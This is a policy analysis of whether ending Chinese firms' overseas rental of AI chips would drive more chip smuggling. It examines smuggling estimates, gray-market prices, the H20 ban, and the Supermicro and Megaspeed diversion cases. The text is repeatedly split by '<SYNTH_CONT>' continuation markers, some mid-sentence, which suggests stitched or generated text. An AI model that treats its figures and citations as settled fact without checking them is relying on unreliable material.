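One objection is that smuggling flourished even when firms could rent all the chips they wanted. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. CNAS's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. If legal renting did not prevent this, ending it may not increase smuggling much.

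The objection is right about the buyers who were already smuggling, and the rule changes little for them. They could have rented chips legally for less but did not, so they must have wanted something that renting could not provide. A university with military ties may not want its work on a foreign company's machines. Other buyers may fear that Washington will cut off their access, or may be unable to send their data abroad.

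Some of them may have found smuggled chips cheap. In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia's AI chips cost less to rent in China than in the United States, although no one could lawfully sell the best of them there. A markup of 1.5 to 2 times is hard to reconcile with those rents, unless the chips' owners were losing money. If smuggled chips cost less than the prices assumed in the table above, more of the displaced firms will buy them.

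But the argument is about firms that chose to rent, and past smuggling is weak evidence of how they would act. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have not yet had to manage without foreign data centers. Years of smuggling have also left dealers, shell companies and shipping routes that a new buyer can use at once. Past smuggling therefore supports the premise that illegal routes exist, but it weakens the idea that renting kept demand for them low.

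### Whether the illegal routes can grow

ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* points out that an advanced chip fits in a shoebox. Smugglers can therefore move the thousands needed for a supercomputer, which would have been enough to train a leading model a few years ago. The 2,400 H100s in the order CNAS describes could repeat DeepSeek V3's training in about seven weeks.

Today's large clusters would be harder to supply by smuggling. ByteDance's 36,000 B200s in Malaysia are equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, or nearly 40 orders of that size. Besides fast links, a training cluster needs identical chips and engineers who can keep them running. Nvidia's newest systems are even harder to smuggle, because 72 chips come in a liquid-cooled rack that weighs more than a ton. Older eight-chip servers are easier to relabel and ship, and CNAS found that smugglers had passed them off as tea or toys.

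This limits training more than inference, so a company could serve its users with smuggled servers and save its best lawful clusters for training. But according to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do roughly the opposite, moving training home and running inference overseas. Training at home would require large clusters inside China, and if there weren't enough licensed and Chinese-made chips to build them, smugglers would find that demand the hardest to meet.

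Smugglers may get help from the Chinese government. *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report that the Ministry of State Security has spent at least two years helping Chinese companies obtain advanced chips, with a team that reports directly to the minister. A state agency can supply money, false identities and protection that a private dealer cannot.

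But smugglers have sent many of their shipments through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which are among the five countries for which the November rule requires chip licenses. Konstantin Pilz of the Center for Technology and Statecraft told Rogelberg that smuggling networks would probably have to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. So on the same day, BIS raised demand for smuggled chips and made them harder to supply. If smuggling falls in 2027, that will not disprove the substitution argument, because smuggling might have fallen further if renting had stayed legal.

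### Lawful alternatives

**Permitted chips.** The H200 is the best substitute for rented chips that a firm can lawfully own in China. The Select Committee reports that Beijing approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that more than 400,000 chips could reach leading Chinese AI firms. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so these chips would replace over 40% of a loss of 900,000 H100-equivalents. If the reported limit of 75,000 per customer holds, those three companies could buy only 225,000, or 25% of the loss.

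The Chinese government may limit H200 imports more tightly than the American government does. Feith testified that China had not received any H200s as of April, and that some officials in Beijing might want to force developers to use Huawei's chips. He also suggested that some buyers were waiting for better chips or already had them through smuggling, remote access and purchases abroad. If rentals were one reason for the weak demand, losing them should make the H200 more attractive. The Institute for Security and Technology cites reports that Beijing approves some imports only if the company also buys Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio. Beijing could relax that condition if its developers run short of chips.

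Huawei's chips cannot fill much of the gap soon. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, or about 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei presumably sells everything it can make, and its output depends on manufacturing equipment and scarce memory chips. Another million orders from ByteDance would not increase that output by next summer, but would raise the price and push out some other customer.

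Over several years the effect could be larger. Tan notes that cloud controls might lead Beijing to speed up its effort to replace American chips. Feith replies that this effort is much older than the chip controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American restrictions. That is a fair answer to the claim that controls cause self-reliance, but it doesn't rule out that they speed it up.

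**Renting in the United States.** Pilz told Rogelberg that American data centers appeal to Chinese companies because they are a predictable way to get the chips. Rogelberg also reported a SemiAnalysis projection that Chinese investment in American data center compute will reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the Center's estimate that ByteDance rents about 60,000 Blackwells there, which would cost under $5 billion at Tencent's price. The projection may include whole campuses and long contracts. If it is roughly right, American data centers could absorb more of the displaced demand than smugglers could.

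Chinese developers have become good at using less compute. The Select Committee credits DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot with a focus on lightweight, efficient models. But a developer that learns to train a model with half the chips will often train a bigger model or run twice as many experiments. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described a shortage of advanced chips as a major constraint, and SemiAnalysis expects Chinese cloud companies' leasing of overseas data centers to double between 2026 and 2029. The premise that demand will persist looks sound at current prices, but if prices doubled, firms would drop their least valuable work first and would not replace all of the lost compute.

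Some of these options would reduce smuggling more than others. H200s and American rentals together could plausibly replace a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents within a year or two, though the US government could cut off either. The premise that lawful substitutes are worse or scarce is therefore only partly true for now. It would become much more accurate if Congress ended H200 licenses and BIS also restricted American rentals.

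### Overseas data centers as cover

Closing the rental route might also *reduce* smuggling. CNAS modeled two main ways of getting chips into China. In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies outside China, order large quantities directly from server makers, and send part of each order to China. A real data center with Chinese customers is excellent cover because it explains both the size of the order and the Chinese money behind it. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces the ownership of Megaspeed, a Southeast Asian company under US scrutiny that imported $4.6 billion of chips.

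Under the rule, a cloud company can no longer explain a huge order by pointing to its contract with a Chinese developer, unless it has a license. It has to name other customers, and a supplier can check whether they exist. This should make large front companies harder to run, but it does less to stop shell companies that buy a few servers at a time.

Ending rentals could increase smuggling by leaving data center operators with idle chips to sell. An operator in Malaysia that loses its main Chinese tenant in February will have thousands of idle chips, possibly debts, and contacts at a company that badly wants the chips. It could sell a B200 into China for perhaps $105,000, but it could also rent the chip to someone else for $80,000 over three years and still own it afterward. As long as compute is scarce worldwide, most operators have little reason to risk smuggling. Smuggling would become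 more tempting if the market for AI chips weakened, or if the data center were too remote or poorly run to attract other customers.

How far these effects offset each other depends on how much past smuggling went through cloud companies. If cloud companies handled most of the large shipments, the rule could remove much of the trade that would grow according to the substitution argument.

### The case for leaving access open

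Nvidia's chief executive now concedes that smuggling happens. In written testimony, Huang (2026) said he had come to recognize that no company alone could stop it, and pointed to new Nvidia software meant to help detect it. At the same hearing, he told senators there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. If so, rentals gave China nearly everything the chip controls were meant to deny it, which is the main argument for the November rule. That is also a reason to expect that firms that lose remote access will try to get the chips themselves. Nvidia argues for access on different grounds, saying that it keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology.

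Supporters of restrictions in Congress draw the opposite conclusion. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, wants the door to advanced chips "slammed shut." Mike Lawler, the sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in export controls. On this view, if smuggling might increase, the government should enforce the chip controls harder rather than leave rentals open.

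Some analysts would keep renting legal because it preserves U.S. leverage. RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argues that renting would let the United States permanently keep its edge in AI chips, whereas selling them would give that edge away. An article in Just Security likewise describes cloud services as a source of more lasting leverage than chip sales. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that cloud providers already measure usage for billing and could in principle revoke access in real time, which no one can do with a smuggled chip. If the rule led Chinese firms to replace 100,000 rented H100-equivalents with 100,000 smuggled ones, China's total compute would be unchanged, but the United States would lose its control over that part of it, a loss the (1 − *s*)*R* test doesn't measure.

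The leverage has limits. Tan, who sets out the arguments on both sides, notes that Washington can use it only once. While Washington waits, Chinese developers keep training models, and they would still have those models after a cutoff. The threat also weakens as Huawei improves. Unused leverage has some value in negotiations, but it is hard to say how much. China also has leverage of its own. In 2025, it answered an expansion of American export controls with sweeping restrictions on rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets.

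The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, but it gives them much less access to data held by a Malaysian operator with no American parent. The value of watching Chinese developers is therefore mainly a reason to let them rent from American companies, preferably in the United States, and those rentals remain legal. If the rule moves ByteDance's work from Johor to Texas, US agencies may learn more than before. Rhodium estimated that under a similar policy, in which Chinese firms rent through large American cloud companies, the American lead in compute would shrink from 7 times in 2027 to between 3 and 5 times by 2030.

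One possible compromise is a "tiered cloud," which members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology discussed. It would combine strict checks and limits on where customers can use the newest chips with broader access to older ones. A firm that could still rent H100s would have less reason to buy them from a smuggler, but it would still want the newer Blackwells, which smugglers also sell.

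## What happened to smuggling when legal supply was cut

If losing rented chips pushes Chinese firms toward smugglers, earlier cuts in their legal supply should have had a similar effect. This is hard to check because nobody keeps a count of smuggled chips. Estimates are based on court cases, news reports and online listings, plus a guess at what those sources miss.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In April 2026, Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute, and the upper bound more than half. Epoch calculated the total once from chips diverted from lawful supply chains outside China and again from chips resold inside China. The two results should roughly agree because nearly every smuggled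 chip is both diverted and resold.

Epoch AI's diversion method starts with twelve alleged cases totaling 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of that total. Epoch AI lowers the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then divides it by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators and journalists have discovered. Its median estimate of that share is 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%. Nobody has measured the share, so Epoch AI relies partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it estimates detection rates of 25% and 33%.

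The estimate depends heavily on this guess about how much smuggling has been discovered. In a rough version of the calculation, the reported cases add up to about 191,000 H100-equivalents, counting three quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of Megaspeed's, since both amounts are in doubt, and the other ten cases in full. If the reports are 80% accurate, that falls to 153,000. Starting from 153,000, the true total is about 190,000 if investigators and journalists have discovered 80% of all smuggling, 610,000 if they have discovered 25%, and 1.5 million if they have discovered only 10%. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can account for almost the whole range.

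News since April gives reasons both to lower and to raise the inputs to this estimate. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) notes that Nvidia now says it has located "substantially" all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Excluding that case would lower the middle figure above from 610,000 to about 435,000. But the paper also cites a report that one alleged network moved about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than all twelve of Epoch AI's cases combined. If that is true, a detection rate of 25% or less was a reasonable guess.

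The resale method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Journalists can find these dealers fairly easily because selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, which is why people call the trade a gray market. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The midpoints of those ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, which gives a total of about 118,000 chips. Epoch AI then adds roughly a fifth for buyers who import chips without a dealer. Its resale estimate for the whole period is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

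The group combines the methods by averaging random draws from the two distributions, with more weight on diversion. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions include some very high values that pull the averages up. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the errors in the two methods are unrelated. They are probably somewhat related, since five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and some of the servers that dealers were selling in 2025 may have come from the Supermicro scheme. The published interval is therefore probably too narrow.

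### The other estimates

The CNAS median of 140,000 chips covers only 2024 and comes with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk extended that figure through 2025. Epoch AI's comparison of the medians, which reruns the CNAS model and gets 136,000, looks like this:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips: CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for the rest | 136,000 | 216,000 | 378,000 |
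| Chips: Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents: ChinaTalk | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| H100-equivalents: Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI and CNAS disagree mostly about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that H100s and H200s made up 83% of the 2024 total, compared with 67% in the CNAS model, and that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

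The rough agreement between the estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its dealer model largely from the same source. The best independent support comes from listings on three Chinese online marketplaces. CNAS searched them and found 132 listings for controlled chips, with a claimed stock equal to about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. But dealers may exaggerate their stock, and two dealers may advertise the same servers.

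In the Epoch AI rows, the number of smuggled chips grew by two thirds in 2025, while their total computing power tripled. The increase in computing power therefore came mostly from better chips, which smugglers would have carried whatever the US government did about legal sales.

### The 2025 ban on the H20

The April 2025 ban on Nvidia's H20 is the closest thing to an experiment on this question. In May, several Chinese distributors began selling banned B200s to data center suppliers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025). The Financial Times, the source of that finding, counted at least $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in the three months after the ban. The newspaper relied on sales contracts, company filings and several people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia AI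 chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite U.S. curbs* (2025). On July 14, Nvidia announced that the U.S. government would let H20 sales resume.

One seller from Anhui province accounted for a large part of the trade. Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China* reports that this company and its affiliates had sold nearly $400 million of B200 racks since mid-May, at $489,000 per rack. If each rack held eight chips, as a standard B200 server does, they sold about 6,500 chips, or 16,000 H100-equivalents, in about two months.

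Epoch AI estimates that the full $1 billion of smuggled hardware came to about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. Before the ban, China had bought almost $18 billion of H20s in a little over a year. Those chips came to about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or around 45,000 per quarter. On paper, smugglers supplied about as much arithmetic speed as the ban took away, though only about 25% of the dollar value.

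But smugglers were already busy before April. In Epoch AI's model, they brought in about 52,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2024, when H20 sales were legal. The $1 billion in sales that the Financial Times documented during the ban is no larger than that. The newspaper must have missed some deals, so the real total was higher, but how much higher depends on another guess about detection. We also don't know how much less smugglers would have sold without the ban.

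The launch of Nvidia's Blackwell chips explains the timing equally well. Nvidia launched them in December 2024, and B200 shipments in the Supermicro case began in April 2025, the same month as the H20 ban. The B200 is about 17 times as fast as an H20 and had never been legal to sell in China, so Chinese companies would have wanted it even without the ban. The Anhui dealer opened in February, two months before the ban. The Financial Times investigation *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* links the opening to speculation that Trump would stop H20 sales, but a dealer preparing to sell the first Blackwells would have opened at about the same time.

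The rise in Epoch AI's 2025 estimate does not help settle the matter either, because part of the rise during the ban comes from an assumption based on the Financial Times report about the Anhui dealer. Because of that dealer's reported sales, Epoch AI assumed that the biggest dealers could sell up to 40,000 chips a year during the ban, compared with about 12,000 at other times. That is sensible if the goal is to estimate the total, but citing both the estimate and the newspaper as evidence counts the same report twice. Epoch AI also widened its range for the number of dealers in 2025 to between 20 and 200, because it did not know whether the market had grown or shrunk.

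A convincing test would also show smuggling fall once legal sales resumed, but this was never properly tested because Beijing restricted H20 imports soon after Washington allowed them again. According to Epoch AI, gray-market demand seemed to drop at first when the ban ended, as the substitution argument predicts. It is unclear whether demand recovered when the H20s failed to arrive. Smuggling didn't stop, though. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found Chinese universities acquiring restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026.

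The H20 ban also differed from the loss of rented chips in two ways, with opposite implications for smuggling. Firms that lost the H20 could still rent much better chips in Malaysia, so they were under less pressure to smuggle than firms that rent will be under the November rule. But H20 buyers already had data centers in China and engineers to run them, so they could install a smuggled server the week it arrived. A firm that has always rented may have nowhere to put one.

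As evidence, the October 2023 ban on the A800 and H800 has the same weaknesses. Before then, journalists had mostly found smugglers moving tens of chips at a time. That month, CNAS researchers estimated a 50% chance that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later median estimate for that year was more than ten times as high. The ban may have caused much of that increase, but AI companies everywhere were also scrambling to buy H100s in 2024.

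### What gray-market prices show

Prices help because they reflect both demand for chips and how many chips smugglers can deliver. Chinese dealers also have to quote prices, even if they keep their sales volumes secret. The best price series is for servers with eight B300s, Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell chip. The Next Web (2026) cites Reuters for the first two prices below and also gives a US list price of about $550,000. The third price comes from *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (Tom's Hardware), which summarizes Financial Times reporting.

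| Date | Price in China | Multiple of US list price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | 1.0 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 1.8 |
| Mid-2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2.0 |

The first price is the most surprising. In late 2025, a smuggled B300 server cost about the same as one sold legally in America, even though China was receiving few H20s and Washington had only just begun to approve H200 sales. If losing the H20 had left Chinese companies desperate, they would have bid the price up. Reports that CNAS collected suggest that smuggled chips were also fairly cheap in 2024, and that dealers delivered within weeks. Smugglers seem to have kept up with demand easily in both years.

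In 2026 smugglers stopped keeping up with demand. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro in March, and other investigations put more smugglers under pressure. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* attributes the price rise to this crackdown, which left little supply, and to strong demand from Chinese technology companies. The price of a server with five-year-old A100s also roughly tripled, to as much as $82,000, according to Tom's Hardware, and some companies modified gaming chips to run AI models. Chinese customs had meanwhile frozen imports of legally approved chips, so buyers lost legal and smuggled supply at the same time.

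Chinese firms could still rent chips freely outside the country throughout this period. Some buyers nonetheless paid double the American price to have the chips at home, which suggests that renting was a poor substitute for those buyers. For firms that now rent, the main difference would be cost, since smuggled chips at twice the list price are much more expensive than renting was. Nvidia told the Financial Times in 2025 that building data centers from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically," but many Chinese buyers were apparently still buying smuggled chips a year later.

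The biggest companies may never appear as buyers, because they can rent from less visible owners. The Standard reports that many of them avoid keeping Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear US sanctions. Grunewald describes Chinese financing documents in which Moonshot AI rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

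### The first weeks of the November rule

Early reactions to the remote-access rule show legal supply shrinking fast. In a December 4 analysis for SemiAnalysis, Nanos and colleagues relay a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. Banks have paused loans for related projects, and data center operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

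These reports, like the $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business that AIAIAI.FYI cites from SemiAnalysis, cover how much compute Chinese firms may lose but not how much of it they will replace illegally. Most existing renters have lost nothing so far, because operators have until February 17 to get a license and shipments already in transit on November 19 may still arrive until December 21. A firm that expects to lose its chips in February might buy smuggled ones early, but nobody has reported that yet.

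The gray market was still operating after the rule. On November 24, WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* described Chinese companies that openly advertise restricted chips on their websites and in catalogues. Several of them offered to resell the chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong. If those offers were real, the dealers had chips to spare for export, which would be odd if Chinese firms were desperate enough to buy every chip they could find. But the advertisements are weak evidence that the dealers had the chips in stock.

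The Commerce Department also tightened enforcement within days of the rule, adding Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations to the Entity List on November 23, according to Rhodium Group. This will make the rule's effect harder to separate from that of tougher enforcement, much as the arrival of Blackwell chips complicates the H20 case.

### Reconciling 1.5 gigawatts with 660,000 chips

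On November 12, a week before the rule, Patel and colleagues first published SemiAnalysis's figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips in China, so the figure cannot reflect any response to the rule. It comes from a model, sold to SemiAnalysis subscribers, that tracks where Nvidia's chips go after production. The figure excludes the H20 and Nvidia's other chips for the Chinese market.

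Epoch AI's estimate is in chips, so comparing it with SemiAnalysis's figure requires converting it to power. Including its share of server and cooling power, an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, a B200 about 2 and an A100 about 0.8. Epoch AI's chip mix implies roughly 280,000 H100s and H200s, 140,000 Blackwells and a few tens of thousands of A100s through 2025. Together they would draw about 0.7 gigawatts, a little less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure. The top of Epoch AI's range, about 1.1 million chips, would draw around 1.6 gigawatts.

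The gap is partly due to timing, since Epoch AI's count ends in December 2025 and SemiAnalysis's figure includes most of 2026. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of apparent AI server trade in public trade statistics for 2026, much of it direct imports into China. The servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too much for ordinary servers. At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers with a total of 220,000 chips. If the chips were Blackwells, they would draw about 0.4 gigawatts.

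Some of that trade may be lawful, since China can import H200s under license. But Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since December 2025, which would be worth perhaps $1.5 billion. The average value of the imported servers also jumped in 2026, when gray-market prices were doubling, so the total value of imports may have risen more than the number of chips.

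Epoch AI's median and the 2026 trade together come to about 1.1 gigawatts. The remaining 0.4 gigawatts in SemiAnalysis's figure would be another 200,000 Blackwells, or 500,000 H100-equivalents. If smugglers brought them in before 2026, the total through 2025 would be close to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, which is well above Epoch AI's median but inside its interval. The two estimates are therefore compatible, and SemiAnalysis's figure is a reason to think the true number is in the upper half of Epoch AI's range.

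This assumes the 1.5 gigawatts include servers and cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the figure into as many as 1.5 million chips at one kilowatt each, which is what a B200 draws by itself. That many B200s would equal 3.75 million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China has. A total between 1.1 million H100-equivalents (if all the chips were H100s) and 1.9 million (if all were B200s) is much more believable.

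China also records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records in exports to China. China lists the country where a server was made, and Taiwan lists the country it shipped the server to, so a lawful server that passes through Malaysia produces the same mismatch as a smuggled one. SemiAnalysis calls the gap proof that smuggling is "undeniable," but the average prices are much better evidence.

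### Signs of substitution to watch for

A higher price alone will not show that former renters have turned to smugglers, because a crackdown raises prices too. It takes the price and the volume together to tell the main possibilities apart:

| Gray-market price | Volume smuggled | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | Former renters are buying |
| Higher | Lower | Enforcement is cutting supply |
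| Lower | Higher | Overseas operators are selling idle chips into China |
| Lower | Lower | Buyers have found other compute |

Several of these things could happen at once. If former renters start buying just as enforcement tightens, the price will jump but the volume may hardly change, and the result will look a lot like the first half of 2026.

Order sizes could help distinguish displaced renters from other buyers of smuggled chips. One dealer told reporters in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, according to Epoch AI, but firms that rent abroad use thousands of identical chips in a single cluster. A run of orders for several thousand matching Blackwells would suggest displaced renters, especially if prices of A100s and other old chips stayed flat. Chip rental prices inside China could also be a useful indicator.

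Volumes are harder to observe. Trade statistics come out with a delay, and the figures analysts now watch won't capture smugglers who move from Malaysia to Japan or Europe. But anyone can repeat the CNAS search of online marketplaces, and doing so now would provide a baseline count from before most renters lose their chips. Southeast Asian operators are also trying to sell servers. If thousands of these go to little-known companies with no obvious use for them, some are probably on their way to China.

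The largest complication is a stock of legal chips just outside mainland China. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several major internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The whole stock would replace two thirds of the roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese firms rent outside the United States. If Beijing releases the chips in the spring, gray-market prices could fall even though the rule has taken away most foreign rentals. If Beijing holds them back, some of the smuggling that follows will result from Chinese policy as much as from American policy.

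## How chips are diverted and which checks could catch it

Most chip smuggling begins with an ordinary sale. Nvidia sells a chip to a server maker, which builds it into a machine and sells the machine to a company that promises to use it outside China. That company, or a broker it deals with, then sends the machine to a Chinese buyer. At the Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang said this happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer," according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

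Each company in the supply chain normally checks only its own customer. A trader can smuggle a few servers past customs, but firms that lose access to rented clusters would want thousands of matching chips. An order of that size has to go through a server maker and a declared buyer that looks legitimate, so the checks on those two matter most.

### Server makers and Nvidia's "no sell" list

Nvidia keeps a list of companies it refuses to supply. The list is weak because Nvidia sells mostly to server makers, which can still supply the companies on it. Nvidia added Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company now on the Entity List, in June 2025. Yet Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers, according to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations. One possible supplier was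 Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

Aivres can buy Nvidia chips without a license because it operates in the United States. It needs a license to send them to a prohibited buyer abroad, but Aivres itself is the first to judge whether a buyer is prohibited. McGuire calls this a loophole. Closing it may take a new law, since BIS's powers mostly begin at the border. Nvidia could partly close it sooner by supplying only server makers that honor the "no sell" list.

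### The Supermicro indictment

A server maker's compliance staff are supposed to establish who a foreign buyer is and whether it will use the machines itself. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say insiders defeated this check. According to Epoch AI, the Justice Department charged several employees and arrested an executive, accusing them of steering $2.5 billion of servers to a pass-through company, called "Company-1" in the indictment. Brokers who worked closely with the defendants then allegedly moved most of the machines to China.

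The $2.5 billion is what Company-1 bought, and it is easy to mistake for the amount that reached China. Prosecutors give a specific value for only about a fifth of it:

| Value | What prosecutors allege | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| $510 million | Reached China in April and May 2025 | About 29,000 |
| Over $1.25 billion | Went to China in total ("most" of the servers) | Over 70,000 |
| $2.5 billion | Company-1 bought it | About 141,000 |

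The last number in the table comes from Epoch AI, and the other two assume the same mix of chips. At $510 million of servers in two months, or about $250 million a month, the network could have moved the other $2 billion in eight months. The larger figures are therefore believable, though the indictment is only an accusation.

Prosecutors also say that Company-1 had nowhere to store or use so many servers. Epoch AI estimates that it bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. If each B200 draws 2 kilowatts and each of the others draws 1.4, the chips would need about 136 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes use. Anyone who had asked for Company-1's electricity contract should have seen that it could not run that many chips.

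BIS eventually put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1, and the indictment made the allegations public long afterward. A stricter questionnaire would not have helped much if the people who filled it in were part of the scheme. The check has to come from someone with no stake in the sale, or from a colleague who notices the scheme and reports it. Paying whistleblowers is meant to encourage such reports.

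### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a harder case because it did run data centers. It rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, mainly Alibaba, which was legal at the time. The suspicion is that a large share of the chips it imported never went into those data centers.

In the fall of 2023, the Commerce Department extended the chip controls to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. Three weeks later, according to McGuire, who draws on New York Times reporting, a holding company belonging to Megaspeed's chief executive, Alice Huang, transferred its ownership to a newly created Singapore company. Four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Because it was Singaporean on paper, suppliers could ship it billions of dollars of chips without a license.

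#### Chips imported and chips counted

Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000, mostly B200s by Epoch AI's estimate, come to about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

Two dollar figures circulate for the case. Bloomberg's $4.6 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, including the chips that Nvidia found. Epoch AI's $1.7 billion covers only the gap, and it matches a simple proportion:

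$4.6 billion × 50,000 ÷ 136,000 ≈ $1.7 billion

If the uncounted chips were mostly B200s, this is probably too low, since B200s cost more than the average chip in the total.

A chip that Nvidia did not count may still be in Malaysia. Huang testified that servers often stay in their boxes for weeks or months before installation, and Nvidia now says it has located "substantially" all of the missing chips. But Malaysiakini's *Nvidia didn't find evidence chips sent to M'sia diverted* (2026) reports that he also said the staff who visited got the impression Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes." Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then stopped shipments to the company. Nvidia found no evidence of diversion during the visits, but this is weak evidence that nothing is missing, because the host could cut the inspections short.

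An earlier Nvidia inspection had the same weakness. The $120 million order of smuggled H100s that CNAS described was arranged by a broker for a Chinese appliance company. According to Epoch AI, the order was so large that Nvidia staff had to visit the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Checking the installation does not show whether the equipment will stay there.

#### What investigators have established

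The Department of Justice (2026) gave the official timeline in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity, and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

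BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, about two years after the investigation began and 17 months after the end-use check. The listing covers seven companies (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026), and BIS will by default deny applications to send them controlled goods. BIS justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but did not say that any diversion had occurred. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

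No charges against Megaspeed had been reported by late November, although the Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six other chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and announced an audit of its inventory, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to learn whether Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, sent chips on to other countries, AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reported. Their findings could independently settle part of the question of whether Megaspeed diverted chips.

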